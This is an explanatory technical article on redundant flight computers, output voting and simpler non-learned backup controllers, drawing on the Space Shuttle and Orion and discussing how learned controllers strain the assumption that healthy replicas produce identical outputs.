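# Redundant replicas and non-learned backup controllers for AI-controlled systems

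## What redundant computers and backup controllers are for

Redundancy means installing more copies of a part than a system needs, so that the system keeps working when one fails. Designers of aircraft and spacecraft apply it to the computers that steer the vehicle. Several identical computers do the same work in parallel, and a separate, simpler controller takes over if they all fail together. Engineers developed this scheme for handwritten programs. It assumes that working copies given the same inputs produce the same outputs, which seems obvious for handwritten programs but is much less safe to assume for a controller trained on data.

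Redundant computers and backup controllers protect a control loop. Sensors measure quantities such as the vehicle's speed and the angle of its nose. A controller, a program running on a computer, turns the measurements into commands. Actuators such as motors, valves and hydraulic pistons carry out the commands, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure the result. If the computer stops, the actuators hold their last position or go slack, and nothing corrects for the next gust of wind.

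Many machines can safely stop when a computer fails. A factory robot can cut its own power and wait for a technician. An aircraft at cruising height cannot stop, and stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. The time available for recovery may also be very short. Sklaroff's 1976 paper, *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, describes flight phases, including launch and landing, that leave less than one second for recovery. A crew cannot diagnose a dead computer and start a spare in that time, so the spare has to be running already.

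Each of these running computers is a *replica*, one of several computers running the same software or trained model on the same task at the same time. The replicas that together act as the primary controller form the *redundant set*. A *voter* compares their outputs and chooses the one to use. In the systems considered here, the controller in reserve is a *non-learned backup controller*, a separate, simpler controller with hand-written rules or control laws. A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the primary to the backup.

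### Three kinds of fault

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a damaged memory cell. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure happens when the system no longer delivers correct service. Redundancy is useful because one computer can fail while the system that contains it keeps working. The paper lists 31 likely classes of fault, but a designer of redundant controllers can do much of the work by considering three broad kinds.

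A random hardware fault affects one computer at one moment, as when a part wears out or a high-energy particle passes through a chip and turns a stored 0 into a 1. Such a particle may have caused an incident on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an unofficial copy of the US accident investigators' record. Airbus (2025) announced a month later that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC considers a cosmic ray more likely, because no burst of solar protons was under way that day (SIDC, *Single Event Upset*).

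A design fault is present in every copy. In 2015 the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. A software counter in the generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and all the units could then shut down at once, cutting off the aircraft's entire alternating-current supply. (The figure fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ ticks, or 248.55 days.) Units that start together and count at the same rate reach the limit together, however many the aircraft carries. The remedy was to change the design, through new software that the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) made compulsory.

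The third kind is a wrong decision by software that is working as built. A driving system that has rarely encountered an overturned lorry may classify one as open road and drive into it, even though every chip works and the program runs as its developers wrote it. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who may discover this only from the consequences. Car makers call this problem functional insufficiency, the term used in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers both incomplete specifications and components that perform too poorly.

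A single incident can involve both random faults and design faults. In the JetBlue case, a preliminary assessment by Airbus identified the software design of the A320's elevator and aileron computers as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was still open in the NTSB Reports record. If both explanations hold, a random fault supplied the bad data and a design fault let the data reach the control surfaces. The Qantas Flight 72 accident of 2008, which SIDC compares with the JetBlue case, was similar. One of an Airbus A330's three air-data units sent spikes of false data, and a limitation in the flight computers' software allowed those spikes to trigger a dive that injured more than 100 passengers.

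### What each layer is meant to catch

Designers add replicas to catch random hardware faults. These faults occur more or less independently, so two replicas will rarely fail in the same way at the same time, and a faulty replica can be detected because its output differs from that of the healthy ones. Identical replicas don't protect against a design fault, because they all contain it. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, recalled that the Space Shuttle project added a separately written backup because one software bug could bring down four otherwise perfect computers.

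Such a failure, in which one cause makes several replicas fail together, is called a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each of three computers fails on one flight in a thousand, independently of the others. All three then fail on one flight in a billion. If they also share a defect that disables all of them on one flight in a hundred thousand, that defect causes ten thousand times as many total losses as the independent failures do. Adding a fourth or fifth computer with the same defect would barely reduce the risk. In *Common Cause Failure in Critical Avionics Systems*, a podcast from NASA's engineering academy, Hodson names common hardware, shared physical space and external resources as causes besides software. For example, one leak can disable two computers in the same bay.

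The usual way to avoid common-cause failures is *dissimilar redundancy*, which uses redundant units that differ in hardware, software or method. It is mainly meant to catch design faults, and how many it catches depends on how much the units differ. Two teams who write separate programs from the same requirements will avoid many of each other's coding mistakes, but a mistake in the requirements will affect both programs. Dissimilar units can also help with wrong decisions, since a radar may detect a lorry that a camera system misread. Comparing the two then shows that they disagree, but not which one is right.

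The simpler backup has the widest task, because it has to take control whenever the whole redundant set is lost, whatever the reason. It can also guard against a wrong decision that every replica agrees on, but only if something other than a comparison of replicas triggers the takeover. One such trigger depends on how close the vehicle's state is to the edge of the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. The backup is worth having because it is simple, and engineers can analyse and test a small set of rules far more thoroughly than a large program or a neural network. However, a simpler controller can do less. The backup on NASA's Orion capsule, for example, concentrates on keeping the crew alive and getting them home.

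### Fail-safe, fail-silent, fail-operational

Engineers use several terms beginning with "fail" to describe how a part should behave after a fault. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) reports that publications on automated driving widely use several of these terms without defining them, and that the existing definitions are partly ambiguous. Usage varies, and the meanings below are the common ones.

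A *fail-safe* system goes to a harmless state when something breaks. For example, a train's brakes clamp on when the brake pipe loses pressure. Whether a system counts as fail-safe depends on where one draws its boundary. The FAA used the term "failsafe mode" for the shutdown of the Boeing 787's generator control units after 248 days. Shutting down is reasonable for one faulty unit on an aircraft with several, but dangerous when every unit does it at once.

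A *fail-silent* unit stops sending outputs when it detects its own fault, so that it never sends a wrong one. The usual way to build one is the *self-checking pair*, two processors that compare every result and stop sending outputs if the results differ. Orion's main flight computers work this way. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, a computer that finds a mismatch stops all its outputs, resets, recovers the spacecraft's position from the other computers and rejoins them within 22 seconds. Receivers can therefore trust any output that arrives. A unit that isn't fail-silent may send conflicting data to different receivers when it fails, which is called a Byzantine fault. Hodson's *There's A Traitor Among Us* presents self-checking pairs and voting as two defences against it.

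A *fail-operational* system can keep performing its function after a fault, instead of only shutting down safely. A car that steers by electric signal and has two steering motors, each strong enough to turn the wheels alone, is fail-operational for the loss of one motor. If the remaining motor could turn the wheels only slowly, many engineers would call the system fail-degraded instead. A single fail-silent computer is not fail-operational, because it stops producing output after a fault, but several together can be, as long as one is still working when another stops.

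### Why two, three and four computers differ

If two replicas compute a rudder angle and one gives 4 degrees while the other gives 9, comparing them reveals a fault, since healthy replicas should match. But the comparison doesn't show which replica is faulty. The system can shut both down, as a self-checking pair does, or pick one.

Choosing at random which of two computers to remove makes the system no more reliable than a single computer. If each computer has a small probability *p* of failing during the flight, the probability that one of the two fails is about 2*p*. If the system correctly removes the faulty one with probability *c*, it loses control with a probability of about 2*p*(1 − *c*). When the choice is random, *c* is one half and the probability of losing control is about *p*, the same as for a single computer. Sklaroff derived the same break-even point with a fuller formula.

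To do better than comparison alone, a pair of computers needs other evidence, usually from self-tests, which are imperfect. In Sklaroff's system, built-in checking circuits covered 36.9 percent of the central processor's critical hardware. Adding a watchdog timer (an alarm that goes off unless the processor keeps resetting it) and a short test program raised the figure to 88.7 percent.

With a third replica, the system can usually identify which computer is faulty. If the outputs are 4, 4 and 9 degrees, the voter takes 4 and marks the third computer as faulty, without that computer having to diagnose itself. This works as long as no more than one replica is wrong at a time. Once the system removes the faulty computer, only two remain, and comparing their outputs can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

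Voting takes three computers, as Garman put it, so a system that must still vote after its first loss has to start with four. The rule behind that number was "fail operational, fail safe", which meant full capability after one failure and a safe return after a second. Four replicas fit this rule well because the first failure leaves three computers, which can outvote a second faulty one and leave a working pair.

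### Learned controllers and the assumption of identical outputs

The analysis above counts faults, but a voter only measures differences between replica outputs. A difference larger than the voter allows is called a *miscomparison*, whatever its cause. Treating every miscomparison as a fault is sound if the replicas have *replica determinism*, which means that healthy replicas given the same inputs in the same order produce the same outputs. Poledna, Burns and colleagues point out in *Replica Determinism and Flexible Scheduling in Hard Real-Time Dependable Systems* that in a real-time system the outputs must also come in the same order and within a set time.

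Even with conventional software, identical inputs do not guarantee consistent outputs, according to the publisher's description of the book *Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Systems*. Garman gives the example of several computers that must fire a charge on the first cycle after 3:00, each reading its own clock. One reads 2:59.999 and waits a cycle, while another reads 3:00.001 and fires, even though both are healthy. In hand-written programs, engineers can usually find and remove such causes of disagreement, for instance by making every replica use one agreed time.

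A *learned controller* is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network, which is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by trial and correction over many examples, and developers can then freeze them and copy them exactly onto any number of computers. The inputs can be the same sensor readings that a conventional controller would use. The output may be a number, such as a steering angle of 2.3 degrees, or a choice from a list, such as "stay in lane" or "change lane". For a choice, the network typically scores each option and the program takes the highest. The output may also be a probability distribution, such as 70 percent for staying and 30 percent for changing. The program then draws an action at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*.

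Identical copies of such a model can break replica determinism in three ways. First, they can sample different outputs from the same input. Second, their arithmetic can differ, because the same calculation can round differently on different hardware or can lack *batch invariance*, the property that a model's result for one request does not depend on how many other requests are processed with it. Third, their accumulated state, the memory that a controller carries from one moment to the next, can drift apart.

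In each of these cases, the voter registers a miscomparison even though no part has broken. Four healthy replicas might even split two against two, which a single faulty computer among four deterministic ones would not normally cause. A voter that keeps removing the odd one out will discard good computers until too few remain, and the system will then switch to the backup. This is a *false takeover*, one that happens when the primary was healthy and the situation was safe, and it leaves the vehicle with its less capable controller. Designers can make the voter tolerate larger differences, but a computer with a real fault can then stay in the set for longer.

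## Identical copies plus a backup in the Space Shuttle and Orion

The Space Shuttle carried five identical general-purpose computers. During ascent and re-entry, four ran the same IBM-written program as a redundant set, and the fifth ran a separate backup program from another contractor. NASA's Orion capsule, which carried the crew of Artemis II, has a similar layout of four replicas and one backup. The two craft differ mainly in how they detect a faulty replica and in how much the backup has in common with the primary.

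### Why the Shuttle's computers had to match exactly

Spector and Gifford, in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, asked the IBM team in 1984 which alternatives it had considered. One was to have each computer work independently with its own sensors and actuators, but small measurement errors can then produce opposite commands. Close to entering orbit, one computer may calculate an altitude of 100.5 miles and pitch the nose one way, while another calculates 99.5 miles and pitches it the other way. The commands cancel, and the vehicle flies past its target. Averaging data between the computers can keep them in agreement, but the engineers would have had to choose a tolerance for every sensor.

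The team also considered a single master computer with the others on standby. In the worst parts of a flight, the vehicle would start to go out of control about four-tenths of a second after the master failed, too soon for a crew to switch to another computer. Automatic switching would be fast enough, but a faulty computer might run the switching code by mistake and take command of the vehicle, so the engineers decided against having any such code.

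They chose instead to have all four computers calculate the same commands from the same data, so that losing one would hardly disturb the flight. Cox (2007) gives the premise in *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*, a presentation from the Shuttle contractor United Space Alliance, as "identical computers receiving identical inputs and executing identical instruction sequences will compute identical outputs". Buying five computers of the same model met the first condition, but keeping the inputs and instruction sequences identical took a good deal of engineering.

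### Getting the same inputs into every computer

The Shuttle's computers received sensor data over shared serial data buses, which are cables that several devices use in turn. Each computer was connected to 24 buses and shared 23 of them with the others. Eight of the shared buses carried the flight-critical traffic, in four pairs called strings. Normally each of the four primary computers commanded one string and received the traffic on all of them. When computer 1 requested a reading from a gyroscope, the reply reached all four computers at once. The receiving computers had to be ready before the request went out, so the engineers built a delay into the commanding computer's program.

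The Shuttle also had three inertial measurement units, which track acceleration and orientation. The computers had to sample them at the same time, because comparing readings from different times would mean little. Every computer then applied the same selection rule to the three values, such as taking the middle one.

Electrical noise can spoil a message at one computer and leave it intact at the other three, even though all four share a cable. The computers therefore exchanged a code after each input to report whether it had arrived properly. If any computer reported an error, all four discarded the data. According to Spector and Gifford's interviews, after a second error in a row the set stopped using the sensor channel concerned if at least two computers had reported that error, or removed the reporting computer if there was only one.

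### Keeping the programs in step

Computers given identical inputs can still produce different outputs if they process those inputs in a different order. The Shuttle's primary software was priority-driven, meaning an urgent task could interrupt a less urgent one at any moment. Two computers running a few microseconds apart might therefore switch tasks at different points in the program.

To prevent this, the programmers inserted synchronisation points wherever the software might switch tasks, for example when a timer ran out or an input finished. At each point, a computer sent a code to the others over three wires, which allowed eight different codes, and waited until they all showed the same one. If a computer did not show the right code within four or five milliseconds, it had "failed to sync" and the others carried on without it. Garman estimated that the whole arrangement used about 6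 percent of processing, plus some exchanges of data between computers.

Small clock differences could still make healthy computers diverge. In Garman's 3:00 example, one computer reads 2:59.999 and the other reads 3:00.001, a difference of two milliseconds. But the program checks only whether the time has reached 3:00, so one computer fires the charge a whole cycle before the other. They then execute different instructions, and the next synchronisation point may remove a healthy computer.

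The Shuttle's programmers avoided the problem by having the primary software take the time for such decisions from a timer queue instead of the computer's own clock. Each computer's queue listed the times when tasks were due to start, and the software treated the top entry as the current time. Hundreds of tasks started every second, so that entry was always only slightly ahead of the true time. More importantly, it was bit-for-bit identical in all four computers.

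Variables that several tasks shared caused more lasting trouble. A slow task might be calculating a new value for a variable when an urgent task interrupts it and uses that variable. If the interruption comes just before the calculation finishes in one computer and just after it in another, the urgent task uses the old value in the first and the new value in the second. The two programs may then take different branches and fail to synchronise. The programmers could lock a variable while a task was using it, but the computers were too small and slow to lock every one. They protected only the variables that seemed to need it and wrote a justification, called an alibi, for each of the others. They wrote thousands of alibis and had to check them again whenever the software changed. Clemons, one of the IBM engineers, said this had taken years of analysis, though by 1984 the computers almost never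 lost synchronisation.

### Removing a computer from the set

The Shuttle's computers could not switch each other off. When one failed to synchronise, it stopped communicating with the other three but kept sending commands over its own string, so two separate computer systems were briefly sending commands to the vehicle.

Each of the four computers controlled one hydraulic port on the actuator that moved an elevon or the rudder, and all four ports pushed on the same steel bar. Three ports pushing correctly could overpower a fourth. If the pressure difference was large enough for long enough, the actuator bypassed the port that disagreed, and the crew then turned off the failed computer. Because the actuators masked a wrong command, the computers did not have to find the fault instantly, which Sklaroff noted made the detection software much easier to design. That software compared sums of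 the computers' output commands bit by bit, and a computer voted against another only after two mismatches in a row.

A computer failed the first time a Boeing 747 released the Shuttle in the air, during the approach and landing tests of the 1970s. A cracked solder joint kept opening and closing, so the computer mixed a dozen input and output errors with good data. It still reached its synchronisation points on time, which made the failure harder to isolate than if the computer had simply stopped. The set of redundant computers removed it after about four-tenths of a second, or ten control cycles, and the crew landed safely with the rest. Engineers later made the failure a standard test case.

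### Byzantine faults

The input rules above work well when a fault affects one computer or every receiver in the same way. A Byzantine fault, in which a unit sends different data to different receivers, is harder to handle. Goodloe and Pike's *Toward Monitoring Fault-Tolerant Embedded Systems* gives the example of a transmitter that doesn't drive its signal quite high or low enough, so one receiver may read a 1 where another reads a 0.

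Three participants cannot reliably handle even one such fault. Suppose a sensor sends its reading to computers A and B, and any one of the three units may be faulty. A receives 4 from the sensor, but B tells A that it received 9. Either the sensor sent different values, or it sent 4 to both and B misreported its value. If B is faulty, A has to use 4, because a healthy sensor sent it. A cannot tell the two cases apart, so it has to use 4 in both. By the same argument, B has to use 9, so if the sensor was at fault, two healthy computers use different inputs.

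Adding a third computer, C, solves the problem. Each computer forwards the value it received to the other two and then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If the sensor is faulty and sends 4, 9 and 9, all three computers end up with the same three values and choose 9. If B is faulty instead, the healthy sensor sends 4 to all three computers, so A and C each hold at least two 4s and choose 4 whatever B forwards.

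Tolerating one Byzantine fault therefore takes four participants, and tolerating *f* of them takes 3*f* + 1. Lamport, Shostak and Pease set out this result in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* in 1982. The general case follows from the case of three computers. If a method could handle *f* faults among 3*f* participants, three computers could each simulate *f* participants and tolerate one fault, which is impossible. The 3*f* + 1 requirement applies when messages arrive on time and a faulty unit can alter what it passes on. Fewer participants are enough if digital signatures expose any alteration. An outside voter that receives every output directly needs only 2*f* + 1 replicas, because it doesn't depend on their reports about one another.

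Even with four primary computers, the Shuttle could not handle a Byzantine fault that occurred on 13 May 2008, while technicians were loading propellant for mission STS-124. NASA's *Test Stories* traces the fault to a cracked diode in one of the units that passed sensor data to the computers. The crack shortened some of the electrical pulses on the bus, and whether a computer detected a shortened pulse depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. Computer 4 missed them first and disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed as well. During troubleshooting, the remaining two disagreed with each other, so no two computers matched, although all four were working properly.

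The rule for input errors, which Cox lists, explains this sequence. When only one computer reports an error, that computer is judged to be at fault. A weak signal that only the least sensitive receiver misses therefore looks the same as a bad receiver. Goodloe and Pike point out that the system removed good computers one after another while the faulty unit stayed in service. They speculate that the designers may have thought such faults too rare to justify more complex software. NASA attributes the problem to the fault-handling algorithms, since four computers provided enough redundancy for one Byzantine fault. Having 3*f* + 1 computers helps only if they also exchange and compare what they received in the right way.

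### The fifth computer

The Shuttle's original design had no backup flight software. The fifth computer handled non-critical work, such as managing other systems on board. Later, a panel reviewing the plans for the approach and landing tests decided that flying without a backup was an unnecessary risk. According to Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, the panel decided this because the scheme for synchronising the computers was complex and the crew had no direct manual control. Apollo astronauts could bypass all the electronics and fire the small steering thrusters directly, but every Shuttle command went through the computers. Garman dates the idea of loading different software into the fifth computer to 1976.

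NASA also worried about a bug common to all four primary computers. In *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, Humphrey and Price estimated that testing every combination of branches in the primary software would take more than 10,000 years of computer time. They describe three options. NASA could add more internal checks to the primary software, but its designers were already doing everything practical. It could pay an isolated team to write a second full version, but this would cost too much and duplicate functions that a backup didn't need. NASA chose the third option, which was to have a partly separate team write a smaller program.

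For the approach and landing tests, the first backup had only about 12,000 words of code, half of them for flight control. Its original job was to steady the vehicle long enough for the crew to bail out. Orbital flights also required guidance and navigation, so the program grew to almost 100,000 words, compared with more than 400,000 for the primary. NASA had meant to remove the backup after the test flights but kept it because engineers continued to find errors in the primary software, roughly in proportion to how much they were changing it.

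The backup was only partly dissimilar. It ran on the same model of computer as the primary, and its programmers used the same requirements, language (HAL/S) and compiler. The main differences were the people and the operating system. Rockwell International in California led the work on the backup, while IBM wrote the primary in Houston. IBM's operating system was priority-driven, and Rockwell's gave each task a fixed slice of time in every cycle.

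Because of these shared parts, the backup didn't protect against some common-cause failures. The IBM engineers filed about half a dozen reports of compiler errors during the early tests, though most were nuisances. They also considered using another manufacturer's computer for the backup, but decided that it would reduce flexibility and wasn't necessary. Chevers mentions a test in which the primary and backup results agreed very closely but were both wrong. The backup team had been reusing data from the primary's tests to save money, and did more of its own checking afterwards.

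### How the backup followed the flight

While the primary was in control, the backup computer received the same bus traffic, ran its own calculations and produced commands that the vehicle did not use. The engineers called this "listening". Listening kept the backup up to date, but bad data from the primary could also corrupt the one computer meant to replace it, a danger Garman called "pollution".

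The backup accepted only essential data from the primary. It compared the copies that the four computers sent, then checked that the result was reasonable. It also expected each group of sensor data within a set time window. If the primary fetched data on a bus at some other time, the backup stopped listening to that bus. The designers allowed no data generated by the backup software to reach the primary.

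Only the crew could engage the backup, by pressing a red button on a hand controller. This fit the engineers' objection to automatic switching, because no faulty computer could start the takeover. Special hardware then transferred the buses and actuators to the fifth computer. The crew had already designated that computer with a switch setting, as the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook* explains. According to a crew training manual, *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces*, astronauts were to engage the backup on entry if they lost either the redundant set or control of the vehicle. Losing the set meant that all the primary computers had stopped, or that each was operating on its own. The crew generally had to engage the backup within about ten seconds.

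Once the backup was in control, the crew could not switch back to the primary. Garman said the normal advice in a doubtful case was therefore to stay with the primary. He doesn't explain the restriction, but the one-way flow of data probably contributed, since the primary could not receive data on what the backup had done. No crew had used the backup on a mission by the time of the 1984 interviews, and NASA had dropped a planned test of it in orbit.

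### The launch scrub of April 1981

The Shuttle was due to make its first orbital flight on 10 April 1981. About 20 minutes before launch, the crew and technicians started the backup, and it failed to synchronise with the primary, which had been running for about 30 hours with no apparent problem.

The cause was the way the two programs had been joined. The backup worked in fixed time slots and needed to know when the primary would fetch each piece of data. The primary did not originally work that way, so IBM changed it to start nearly all its regular tasks relative to a common cycle counter. A few tasks kept their old schedule, including one that collected commands sent up by ground controllers. These exceptions made no difference as long as the counter started at the right moment.

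The first computer that the technicians switched on calculated a start time that would align its cycles with the vehicle's telemetry, the stream of data sent to the ground. For this it needed the current time, which the software normally took from the top of the timer queue. The first computer's queue should have been empty, and in that case it could read its own clock, because no other computer was running whose clock could differ.

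In 1978 a programmer changed the start-up code to use a common routine for preparing the data buses. The routine contained a short delay, which put an entry in the timer queue. Because the queue was no longer empty, the first computer took the time of that entry, slightly in the future, as the current time. At first the difference was too small to matter. In 1979 another change lengthened the delay from 50 to 80 milliseconds, to avoid overloading the processor at a critical time. The error would now have an effect if technicians switched on the first computer during a 15-millisecond window in each second, a chance of about 1 in 67 each time.

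This happened when they switched on the first computer for the launch. The computer calculated a start time that appeared to be already past when compared with the future time from the queue. The operating system handled late starts by moving them to the next cycle, so almost everything in the primary ran one cycle, or 40 milliseconds, late. The few tasks outside the counter ran on time, which made them one cycle early compared with the rest.

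The four primary computers agreed with one another, so their comparisons showed no fault. When the backup started, however, it detected no fetch of ground commands at the expected time, because the primary was fetching them one cycle early. Following its rule against pollution, the backup stopped taking data from two of the four strings. Engineers restarted the backup's ascent program and reloaded the primary's, but the error remained. Turning the primary computers off and on would probably have cleared it, but the engineers did not consider that safe with a fully fuelled vehicle, and NASA called off the launch.

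By that afternoon the engineers understood most of the fault, and they cleared it that night by restarting the computers. The Shuttle flew two days later with the software unchanged, since the error could arise only at start-up and the team could check for it. About eight hours after lift-off, IBM worked out exactly how the error had happened. A NASA laboratory then spent eight hours switching computers on and off to reproduce it, and succeeded on the 75th attempt. Garman believed the same error had appeared in a laboratory four months earlier, and that the staff had put it down to something odd in the test set-up.

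Neither the late cycle nor the few unconverted tasks would have stopped the launch if the primary had been flying alone, but the backup turned them into a visible failure. Chevers thought the backup had done its job by detecting a real timing error in the primary. He added that if the crew had engaged the backup, it could have ignored the mistimed data and recovered. Garman was less certain of the benefit. The backup protected against bugs common to all four computers, but it also made the system more complex, and people on the project still argued about whether it made the Shuttle more reliable overall.

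### Orion's self-checking modules

Orion also has four primary computers, which NASA calls flight control modules. The main difference from the Shuttle is that the comparison takes place within each module. Each module is a self-checking pair of processors, making eight in all that run the flight software, and can stop its own output without a vote from the other three.

The rest of the spacecraft doesn't have to find a majority, because a silent module sends nothing. According to Kugler's 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*, quoted in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*, the modules have a fixed order of priority, and the spacecraft uses the output of the first one that isn't silent. Lockheed Martin's *Backup Systems are Crucial to a Safe and Successful Orion Mission* instead describes the spacecraft as acting on whichever command arrives first. The difference matters little as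 long as every module still sending has the correct answer, because the answers are then the same.

This arrangement can tolerate more failures than voting with the same number of computers. Voting stops working once only two are left, but Orion can lose three modules and continue on the fourth, which still checks itself. The arrangement also prevents many Byzantine faults, because a module that stops sending cannot give different receivers different values. The network needs the same protection, since a faulty cable or switch could still deliver different values to different modules. The extracts from Kugler's article in A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026) describe network cards that compare two lanes of traffic, switches that check themselves and three separate copies of the network. According to Hodson, NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that launches Orion, uses voting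 instead.

Orion depends on matching replicas as much as the Shuttle did. Every module receives the same inputs, runs the same code and should produce the same outputs. Once a second, the system measures how far each module's clock has drifted and corrects it to the network's time. The network delivers critical messages at guaranteed times, so the modules don't have to listen for one another's requests as the Shuttle's computers did. A module that misses a deadline stops sending output and resets, even if its calculations were right.

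According to NASA, a silenced Orion module needs at most 22 seconds to rejoin the others. An engineer quoted in Kugler's article said that Orion can lose three modules in 22 seconds and still fly on the last. The two statements would be consistent if the engineer meant that three modules might fail before the first could recover, but only NASA gives a recovery time. The Shuttle's designers left it to the crew to restore a failed computer during quiet periods in orbit. Sklaroff had judged restoration too complicated to attempt during launch or landing.

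### A more separate backup

Orion's backup shares much less with its primary than the Shuttle's did. Hirsh and Gupta (2023), in *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)*, explain that the designers made the backup as different as they could because one problem might disable four modules with identical hardware and software. The backup runs on different hardware and a different operating system, and a different team wrote it with a different compiler and no shared software libraries. A compiler error or processor design defect could have affected all five Shuttle computers, but these differences make it much less likely to affect all of Orion's.

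Orion's backup computer is on while the primary is flying the spacecraft, so it has no start-up delay. It can complete a re-entry or a change of orbit on its own. According to NASA, it also keeps the spacecraft and crew safe until the primary recovers, so a takeover need not be permanent, unlike on the Shuttle.

In both craft, an ordinary disagreement removes one replica and the others continue, while the backup is there in case the whole set is lost. The nearest exception on the Shuttle was a two-against-two split, which left no majority and was one of the situations in which the crew would engage the backup. Orion's modules have no equivalent vote. But a self-checking pair has no third processor to show that a difference was harmless, so it has to treat every mismatch as a fault. If healthy processors kept producing different results because of something in the software, all four modules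 could fall silent within the same 22 seconds, and the backup would take over even though no hardware had failed.

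## How outputs are compared and a faulty copy is removed

A voter selects the value that goes to the actuators and determines when a replica should leave the redundant set. It must select the value within the current control cycle, but the decision to remove a replica can often wait for more evidence. Designers can use five basic methods, some of which serve only one of these two functions.

### Five ways to compare outputs

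*Exact comparison* checks whether two outputs are identical in every bit, so there is no threshold to choose. It suits designs like the Shuttle's, in which healthy replicas produce identical outputs, and it can take little computation. According to Sklaroff, comparing the Shuttle's summed commands took less than 0.2 percent of the processor's capacity. Exact comparison misses a fault that gives both replicas the same wrong output, and it treats a harmless difference in the last decimal place as a mismatch.

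*Comparison within a tolerance* treats two numerical outputs as matching if they differ by no more than a set amount. Small rounding differences then don't count as mismatches, but the comparison misses a fault that shifts an output by less than the tolerance. With three replicas, the results can also be ambiguous. If the tolerance is 0.5 degrees, 4.0 matches 4.4 and 4.4 matches 4.8, but 4.0 does not match 4.8.

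A *majority vote* takes outputs from three or more replicas and returns the one that more than half of them gave. It works for choices such as "change lane" as well as for numbers. If two of three replicas give the same wrong answer, the voter returns it and marks the healthy replica as faulty. If all three answers differ, there is no majority and the voter needs another rule. This can happen without any fault when replicas sample their actions.

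*Middle-value selection* sorts the outputs and takes the middle one. With three replicas and one fault, the result always lies within the range of the two healthy values, however far off the third is. With two faults, the method still selects the healthy value if the errors are in opposite directions, but it selects a faulty one if they are in the same direction. It works only for outputs that can be ordered, which excludes choices such as "brake", "overtake" and "turn right".

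*Averaging* takes any number of values and returns their mean, which smooths out small random errors. However, a large error in a single faulty replica is enough to make the mean wrong. The mean can also be worse than any of the individual values. If one replica steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and another steers 10 degrees right, the average steering angle is zero and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

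The table applies each method to four sets of outputs. The correct command is about 4 degrees and the tolerance is 0.5 degrees.

| Outputs (degrees) | Situation | Exact comparison | Comparison within tolerance | Exact majority | Middle value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | All healthy | All differ | All match | None | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4.0, 4.0, 9.0 | One large fault | Third differs | Third differs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
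| 4.0, 4.0, 4.4 | One small fault | Third differs | All match | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 4.0, 9.0, 9.0 | Two identical faults | First differs | First differs | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.3 |

Designers can combine the methods. For example, a voter can send the middle value to the actuators and separately check whether each replica's output is within a tolerance of that value. A single faulty replica then does little harm while the voter is still determining whether it is faulty.

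### The reliability of three voting replicas

Engineers call three replicas with a voter *triple modular redundancy*. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes this kind of redundancy as the main way to protect aircraft electronics against particles that flip bits.

Let *R* be the probability that one replica works for the whole flight. The set works if all three replicas do, which has probability *R*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*). Adding these gives

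3*R*² − 2*R*³.

With *R* = 0.99, the result is 0.9997. The chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 for a single computer to about 3 in 10,000 for the set.

Voting helps only if the replicas are reliable enough. At *R* = 0.5, the set is no more reliable than one computer, and below that it is less reliable, because at least two of the three will probably fail. This matters on long missions. If computers fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, three voting replicas last on average only five-sixths as long as a single computer. Voting improves reliability over periods that are short compared with the life of a computer.

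The formula assumes that the replicas fail independently, so it leaves out common-cause failures. The assumption still applies when each computer runs a separately written program. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, point out that voting among such programs improves reliability only if the programs fail independently.

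The other assumption is that the voter never fails. If it can fail, the total reliability is the set's reliability multiplied by the voter's. A voter with a reliability of 0.99 lowers the total to 0.9897, slightly worse than one computer with no voter. Designers therefore keep voters simple or use several. On the Shuttle, software compared the outputs, but dedicated circuits counted the computers' votes against one another. Sklaroff's team used circuits for the count because they wanted to identify a failed computer more reliably than software would.

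A perfect voter also never removes a healthy replica. Suppose false alarms remove each healthy replica on 4 percent of flights, so the probability that a replica works and stays in the set falls from 0.99 to about 0.95. The chance of losing the set then rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.7 percent, even if false alarms occur independently across replicas.

### Choosing the tolerance

Narrowing the tolerance catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms between healthy replicas. The widest acceptable setting depends on how much error the vehicle can tolerate. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second with a heading error of half a degree moves sideways by about 26 centimetres every second, so it would leave its lane within a few seconds if the error went undetected and nothing else corrected it.

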